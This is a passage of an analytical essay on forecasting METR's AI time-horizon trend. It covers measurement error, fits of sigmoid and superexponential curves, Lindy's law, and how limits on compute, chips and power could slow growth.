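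A handful of machine learning tasks account for the second row. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Barry thinks the jump shows how much a few tasks can change the result. He thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

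The last row covers the imprecision of METR's task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated, so passing them makes a model's horizon look longer than it is.

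Most of these corrections lower the newest horizons and barely change the older ones, so they should flatten the trend line slightly as well as lower it. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023. Opus 4.6, released about 35 months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the newer figure were 40% lower, there would be 6.9 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Even a large error in the latest horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only about a tenth. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling times.

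ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope more. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, their speed would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. This bias would work in the opposite direction to the ones Barry found, and nobody outside METR can tell which effect is larger without data on who did which task.

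The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range by adding tasks that would take people far longer. Its full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure", and part of the difficulty is cost. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a week of professional work, and in the original study about half the attempts at the longer tasks failed. If most of the new long tasks have estimated rather than measured times, as most of the long ones did in January, the current 40-hour horizon could easily be off by a factor of two. That would move a forecast by one doubling, or about four to seven months.

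### What a doubling means

A more basic objection is that AI capability has no true interval scale, which would be a problem even if tasks were measured perfectly. Lewis grants that benchmarks rank models reasonably well, since a model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the benchmark tests. But a ranking doesn't show how much better. Going from never making a scientific breakthrough to occasionally making one would transform the world, while a later rise in the success rate might matter far less, even if it added more points to the score.

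The formula for the ECI shows how deep the problem goes. Suppose a model's capability C rises by one unit a year. Now define a new score K = e^C, and relabel the benchmark difficulties in the same way as E = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^a / (K^a + E^a)

which gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. C climbs in a straight line, K multiplies by 2.7 every year, and no test result could tell us which of them is the real capability. The time horizon is a score of the second kind, and its logarithm is one of the first. In this sense "exponential" describes the ruler as much as the thing it measures.

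This doesn't invalidate trend forecasts, because hours of human work are a more meaningful unit than K. Employers pay for them, and a forecaster can estimate how many a job requires. If the horizon doubles, the tasks a system succeeds at half the time have become twice as long, whether or not the system is "twice as capable". A forecaster can therefore predict when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours without a unit of capability, but the prediction assumes that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate as it has so far.

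On the January tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of general ability at software tasks with its axis labelled in hours, and those labels are accurate wherever difficulty rises steadily with task length.

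The tasks in their data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same line. Suppose that beyond 40 hours each doubling in length adds twice as much difficulty as before. AI systems improving at an unchanged pace would then need 7.2 months per doubling instead of 3.6, and would take 3.4 years instead of 1.7 to get from 40 hours to 2,000. If each doubling added half as much difficulty, the systems would take about ten months. Data from shorter tasks can't show which of these assumptions is correct.

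For some kinds of work, the time a human needs also hardly predicts how difficult a task is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026), which found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. On such tasks, a time horizon is a poor measure of what a system can do, whatever its trend.

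### The argument about realistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026), Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial for us to learn much about jobs from them. Some of his evidence comes from METR's original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or whether its environment changes while the system works. Among tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model got past 30% on the messier half. But the best model then had a horizon of under an hour, so we can't infer from the 30% figure how current models would do.

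METR's answers mostly concern the slope of the trend. Performance had improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, with no sign of a plateau. The trend was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems with human time estimates, and the doubling time was even shorter. Later work by METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

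In a reply posted at Transformer, Witkin objected that these other benchmarks have the same faults as the first: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of the benchmarks. Benchmarks that share these faults can agree with one another and still all be wrong.

The point about training seems to me the strongest of these, in the sense that more benchmarks of the same kind can't answer it.

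If companies concentrate on tasks that a computer can check, scores on all checkable benchmarks will rise together, and their common trend will overstate progress on everything else. METR scored even its messier tasks automatically.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone who knows the project two to eight hours. A working year for someone who knows the project would correspond to 10,000 to 36,000 hours on METR's scale, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the milestone would come 8 to 15 months later. The ratio probably shrinks on long tasks, because a newcomer who spends months on a project gets to know it.

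### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update tested some of the work that its main tasks leave out. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, connects the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Tasks with easily checked answers are also easy to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to cover the work on which AI is improving fastest.

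METR made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR recorded these views in September, before finishing its wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic. In earlier work, it also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

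METR's results on judgment show where AI stood in late 2026 but can't show how fast it is improving. The evaluation-design task reveals especially little about the pace, because models could get much better at it for years without producing a useful design.

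## Can the data show whether growth is about to flatten?

A sigmoid looks like an exponential at first, so a forecaster would see steady doublings whether or not a plateau is coming. A ceiling matters to the forecast only if it is near or below the threshold value. People on both sides of the argument about AI have fitted curves to METR's data to try to find out whether there is a ceiling and, if so, where it is.

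### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

On a logistic curve, doublings take longer as the curve climbs. If the doubling time starts at T, then by the time the measure has reached a value x under a ceiling L, the doubling time has grown to

T / (1 − x/L)

At 1% of the ceiling, a doubling takes about 1% longer than it did at first. At 10% it takes 11% longer, and at 50% it takes twice as long. The curve also lies below the exponential it started on by exactly x/L, the fraction of the ceiling reached.

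If the ceiling is 400 hours, the 40-hour time horizon of late 2026 is 10% below the exponential. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, it is 1% below, and with a ceiling of 40,000 hours, it is 0.1% below. METR's estimate of the current horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so it is too imprecise to distinguish these ceilings. Yet the 400-hour ceiling would keep AI from ever reaching a 2,000-hour horizon, while the higher two would delay that by at most one doubling time.

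METR rejects a logistic fit partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. By this arithmetic, a ceiling of 80 hours would already have cut the horizon to half the exponential's value, so the lack of a slowdown is some evidence against a ceiling that low. It is hardly any evidence against a ceiling of 400 hours.

The fitted ceiling is also extremely sensitive to small errors. Three exact measurements, equally spaced in time, determine a logistic curve completely. If they are a, b and c, the ceiling is given by

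1/L = (1/(ac) − 1/b²) / (1/a + 1/c − 2/b)

Suppose the leading horizon is 4 hours, then 12 hours a year later, then 36 hours a year after that. It has tripled each year, so the growth is purely exponential and 1/L is zero. Changing only the last measurement gives very different futures:

| Third measurement | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | 84 hours |
| 33 hours | 180 hours |
| 35 hours | 564 hours |
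| 36 hours | None |
| 40 hours | None, and the curve reaches infinity 18 months later |

An error of a few hours in 36 is small compared with the uncertainty in this measure. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

More data points average out some of the noise, but this helps less than one might hope. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy data from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as more points came in. With more than 40 points, well into the nearly straight middle of the curve, the fit was still wrong. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data carry plenty of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, while late data do the reverse. Statisticians would call the ceiling weakly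 identifiable from early data, meaning that very different ceilings would produce almost the same data.

All of this assumes that the curve is logistic, which nobody has a particular reason to believe about AI. In the logistic formula, the factor 1 − x/L slows growth slightly from the start, but in other sigmoids the slowing can begin later. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares five curves that start from the same value with the same slope but have different slowing factors. One has no slowing factor and never levels off, and the others level off at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a sigmoid that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part wouldn't be enough to determine that ceiling.

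Early data can easily fail to show that growth is about to flatten if one thing drives the early growth and something else stops it. The first buyers of a new technology may be enthusiasts who behave very differently from the general public, so their purchases give little indication of how many people will eventually want it.

### Plateaus that came late

Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoids fitted to early data usually err by putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. By 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the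 count was at least ten times as high.

United Nations demographers made a similar error, though not necessarily by fitting a sigmoid. Astral Codex Ten points out that in countries with falling birth rates, the demographers kept projecting that the decline was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace.

Turning points are much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted sigmoids to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. The middle one marked the start of a second wave. A sigmoid fitted to the first wave would have correctly predicted when that wave would end but missed the second wave.

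If AI's time horizon followed a logistic curve that initially doubled every 3.6 months, it would be half the value of the matching exponential at the inflection point. That twofold gap is within the error of a single estimate. The time horizon would fall to a third of the exponential's value 3.6 months later and a fifth after seven months, when the slowdown would be hard to miss. Researchers could therefore probably use METR's data to confirm a plateau within a year of the inflection point, but not to predict one much in advance.

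Knowing the cause of the slowdown helps more than extra data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that, for the Zika outbreak in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so a forecaster could have guessed that the turning point would come before then. Fixing the date of the turning point made the estimates much better. A forecaster of AI would need a comparable fact about what will stop the growth.

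### The Wharton team's sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid fitted to the time horizon had its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

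The two teams disagree mainly because they measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in raw time. If a curve predicts 8 minutes for a model whose measured horizon is 4, it is off by a factor of two and the squared error is 16. If it predicts 146 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead of the measured 162, it is off by only 10%, but the squared error is 256. The few models released from late 2024 onward therefore determine almost the whole fit.

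Those few models happened to lie close to a straight line when plotted in minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5, all released between April and August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November with 162. The middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight, so a sigmoid fits these points very well. But they also departed only slightly from an exponential. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's 92 minutes, it would have reached about 186 minutes in November. The measured 162 minutes was 13% lower, which is well within the normal error of these estimates.

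Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since METR didn't choose its line to minimise that kind of error. Measuring the errors on a logarithmic scale also seems better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly a percentage of its size. A miss of 16 minutes is small for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours but large for one with a horizon of four minutes.

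A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. An inflection point in June 2025 would imply a ceiling of between three and four hours, because the models on either side of that date had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out, METR posted a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above that ceiling. The paper's data stopped at the model before Claude Opus 4.5.

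Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR posted an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. By then METR had switched to a new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about five or six hours, still only about half the estimate for Opus 4.6. By November 2026 the leading horizon was around 40 hours.

Astral Codex Ten gives the Wharton fit first place in a mock hall of fame for people who saw a sigmoid too soon. That is a bit unkind, because Ge and colleagues say they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. But they conclude that the increase "is not exponential", which is a much stronger claim than that a forecast is fragile.

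They were right about the fragility, though perhaps not in the way they expected. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from 162 minutes in November 2025 to about nine hours a year later. The actual horizon was more than four times as long, and the new tasks explain only part of the difference. Both the exponential and sigmoid forecasts were too low, the sigmoid by more.

### Two sigmoids multiplied together

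Ge and colleagues also gave a reason why growth might flatten, which deserves more attention than the single curve. They split a model's ability into what the base model can do and what training it to reason adds:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Growth in one ability can therefore keep the total rising while the other levels off. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth, which was slowing when reasoning was introduced and became the main source of growth.

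A theorem describes a simplified model that multiplies several sigmoids together, each representing one technology, with equal growth rates and evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point. After that, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have yet to flatten, so it falls with each inflection point and approaches zero after the last. With a fixed set of technologies, growth therefore keeps slowing. The growth rate in METR's record stayed level for years and then rose, which in this model would require a supply of new technologies, or later ones that improve faster than the earlier ones did.

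The fitted two-part curve stays close to METR's seven-month line until about July 2026 and then flattens. That line would have put the horizon at five or six hours by July, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. According to Faisal, METR found in November that the exponential trend still held.

This doesn't refute the idea that reasoning will level off. It may be leveling off later and at a higher point than the fit suggested, or a third technology may have taken over. In the model, progress stops without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A curve fitted to past horizons contains no information about techniques that haven't been invented, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely such a breakthrough is.

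### A backtest of eight curves

A fairer way to compare curves is to score them on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

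The eight curves included a straight line, a line with one possible break, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola of the form a + b/(t0 − t), which becomes infinite on the date t0. The curves describe the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth and a curve that bends upward means faster-than-exponential growth.

On every measure except WeirdML V2, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well, so the backtest couldn't establish how fast progress is now going. Over six months, a step up to a faster steady pace looks much like a pace that keeps increasing, though the two have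 very different consequences.

The comparison is also a limited test for a plateau, because none of the eight curves was a sigmoid. Five could only bend upward, and the single line couldn't bend at all, so only the broken line and the pair of lines could represent a slowdown. Still, if a slowdown had been in progress by April 2026, the upward-bending curves would probably have predicted badly, and they didn't. The result is good evidence that a plateau had not begun on those three measures by then, but very little evidence about 2028.

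The flat stretch Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks can't explain why the time horizon has kept growing fast. The leading models had passed that stretch by April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of an hour and a half.

Scores on WeirdML V2 rose along a single straight line. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could have been missed. The measures that did accelerate come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

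Progress outside benchmarks may be slower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, since real work is messier than test tasks. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which is more worrying for a trend forecaster. Four months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the horizon for real work could be close to a plateau while the benchmark horizon is still doubling at the predicted rate.

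### Curves that reach infinity

A forecaster who sees one speed-up may expect more. The AI Futures Project did so in the model behind *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The model was used to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, and its two main forecasters each gave roughly 40% probability to a superexponential trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

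If the first doubling takes T, the total time for all the doublings to come is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. After 45 months, the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer.

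A computational physicist who went through the model's published code built a long critique around this. The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The starting horizon and the threshold should matter a great deal, but they hardly affect the forecast. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches ten working years (20,000 hours) after 37 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, it takes 42 months. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the lower start would add almost four years. The 10% mattered more than nearly anything else in the model, yet the forecasters originally gave it no uncertainty range and little justification.

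Early data can't settle whether the 10% is right, for much the same reason that they can't reveal a ceiling:

| Months from the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two columns differ by about a fifth, which is less than the error in a single measurement. The critic also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 2025 data, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, one curve is infinite while the other has reached a horizon of a few months.

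The forecasters could reply that they needed the curve only as far as their threshold, and that a formula can be a good approximation over a limited range even if it fails later. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new abilities than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this, since AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of long projects than of short ones. Neither side had measurements of how difficulty grows at those lengths. The point about limited range is fair, but 37 months is already more than four fifths of the time the curve takes to reach infinity, in the part of the curve where the 10% matters most.

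So far, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that the quantities it had predicted were progressing at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In November 2026 the project nonetheless moved its forecasts much closer, to 2027 for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, along with METR's guess that AI itself was causing most of the increase. Evidence about what is causing a speedup can justify a superexponential forecast in a way that a slightly better fit to a dozen data points can't.

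### Lindy's law

If the shape of the curve shows so little, a forecaster might use the age of the trend instead. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, proposed doing this with Lindy's law on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has already lasted.

He illustrates it with geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor would be amazed to see it erupt within the hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. In each case the visitor assumes they haven't arrived at a special moment.

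The same assumption gives a formula. Suppose we come upon a process at a random point in its life, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the process is a years old, it will end within the next s years only if that fraction is more than a/(a + s). Therefore

chance of ending within s years = 1 − a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance of its ending within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. There is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. With this formula the average is infinite.)

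He uses the rule to shift the burden of proof. People who say that AI progress will stop before it reaches some worrying level should either explain the process that will stop it or say why they expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's law implies. This is a reasonable demand to make of anyone whose only argument is that all exponentials end. The 22% itself is less secure, because it depends on when the clock started:

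| Start of the trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster doubling, from early 2024 | 2.9 years | 41% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% |
| Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar, from 1900 | 127 years | 2% |

By Alexander's wording, a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. METR's record changed pace in about 2024, which would favour the first row. A forecaster can't combine the pace of the recent trend with the age of the long one. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon needs 1.7 years to reach 2,000 hours, and a trend 2.9 years old has a 63% chance of lasting that long. At seven months per doubling, it needs 3.3 years, and a trend 7.8 years old has a 70% chance. The starting date matters much less when the pace and age come from the same trend.

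The formula gives the chance of any change in the trend, including a speed-up like the one in 2024. The trend could also slow from doubling every 3.6 months back to every seven, which would delay the milestone but not prevent it. So the chance of a real plateau within two years should be lower than the figures in the table, though we can't work out how much lower from Lindy's law.

A more basic problem is that the same reasoning gives a very different answer when applied to the height of the curve instead of its age. If we know only that the current level is a random fraction of the ceiling, the chance that the ceiling is at least 50 times higher is 1 in 50. AI would then have a 2% chance of getting from 40 hours to 2,000, compared with the 63% or 70% we get from the curve's age.

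For a quantity that has been growing exponentially, age is the better choice. It takes as long to grow from 1 hour to 2 as from 1,000 hours to 2,000, so someone who looks at a random moment is far more likely to find it at a small fraction of its ceiling than near the middle. Sandberg and colleagues make the related point that sigmoids spend most of their time near the bottom or the top. They think the age rule can give a rough idea of when an inflection point will come if the starting date is known, but they advise caution.

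One reason for caution is that people started asking how long the AI trend would last because it had already gone on for years and was approaching levels that matter to them. So they aren't seeing the trend at a random moment, and it's hard to say in which direction this biases the answer.

Lindy's law is also meant for processes we know nothing about, and we know something about AI. Alexander himself would rather use a model of the process, and offers the law to people who distrust such models. Nobody fully understands why larger AI models trained on more data keep getting better, but much of the growth has come from developers spending exponentially more on computation. We can estimate how long they will be able to afford the chips and electricity without knowing how old the trend is.

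## What could bring the growth to a halt?

Growth would slow if AI developers could no longer keep multiplying the computation that goes into their models, or if extra computation stopped producing better ones.

### Why steady progress needs exponential inputs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the best-known one, usually called the Chinchilla law after one of their models. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next piece of a text:

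loss = c + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training text. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations (FLOP).

If a developer divides computation optimally between model size (N) and training data (D), the removable part of the loss falls roughly as computation to the power −0.15. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts it by about 30%, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by about 30% again.

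To forecast capabilities, we also need to know how computation affects the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that the relationship is probably another power law:

horizon = k·(A·C)^γ

C is training computation, A is the gain from better algorithms, and their product is effective compute. An algorithm that gets the same result from a third of the computation triples A. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ, the exponent relating the horizon to effective compute, is about 0.45, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon then takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, so effective compute must grow exponentially to keep the line on METR's chart straight.

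The evidence for a constant γ is decent but limited. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the model families, and 95% after a correction for the largest models, which had too little training text for their size. But there were only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and returns showed some sign of diminishing at the high end.

### When one input slows down

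Suppose training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. If computation slows to twofold growth, effective compute grows sixfold, and the horizon's growth on a logarithmic scale falls to

ln 6 / ln 12 = 0.72

of its former pace. A four-month doubling time becomes about 5.5 months. The line bends, but it keeps rising.

This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, which they may not, because researchers need computation to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model that dependence with an equation from the economics of growth. If X is the computation spent on experiments,

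dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·X^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to X^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if X^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental computation. If developers split their computation between experiments and training in fixed proportions, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rates of algorithms and the horizon.

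Starting from a four-month doubling time, the two assumptions give very different results:

| Yearly growth in computation | Doubling time if algorithms improve regardless | Doubling time if algorithms depend on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 4 months | 4 months |
| Twofold | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| None | 9 months | Growth eventually stops |

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original time-horizon paper, METR's researchers took a position between the two, expecting that limits on computation would slow the horizon's growth somewhat and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving the growth of computation cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their main model rules out a runaway in which AI improves its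 own algorithms without needing more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, under which the company's computation grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this scenario, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. When they assumed diminishing returns to computation, the delay even for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

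So far the horizon has grown faster than the model predicts. If it doubled every seven months and reached a month in 2029, it would reach a week in late 2027 or 2028, but in November 2026 METR estimated the leading models' horizon at a working week. OpenAI's computation grew at a fairly steady rate from 2018 to 2025, so it can't explain why the horizon began to grow faster in 2024. With γ at 0.45, effective compute must grow about 160-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. If computation accounted for a factor of four, everything else, including reasoning training and longer reasoning when the models are used, accounted for the remaining factor of 40.

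On those figures, if the other gains continued, a fall to twofold growth in computation would slow progress only to 86% of its previous pace. But gains on that scale might come from a one-off change in method that researchers can't repeat every year. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37, which is too wide to settle how much of past progress came from algorithms.

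### Chips and electric power

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, remains the most thorough attempt to find where the physical limits lie. It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, using sites across the US | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
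| Chip production | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency limits training because some steps have to wait for others to finish, however many chips a developer owns. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger, which would take 4.3 years to reach if training compute grew fourfold a year.

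Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips using 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times the power used for Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later study with the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

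In the spring of 2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace the largest site would have 6 gigawatts in 2028.

Growth in planned computing capacity may be slowing mildly, though. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, but the sites on Epoch AI's June 2026 list imply a doubling every ten months. The list has xAI's Colossus 2 reaching the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. Companies may build sites that they hadn't announced by June, so I'd treat ten months as a cautious estimate.

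Growth in chip production has slowed more clearly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Growth at the slower rate would still supply enough chips for the 2030 training run. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and 2.5-fold annual growth would bring the total to about 780 million by the end of 2029. The 2024 study's central estimate was that one run could use 100 million.

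Developers also need chips to run their models for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. If customers take a growing share of the chips, training could slow even if the total supply still grows fast.

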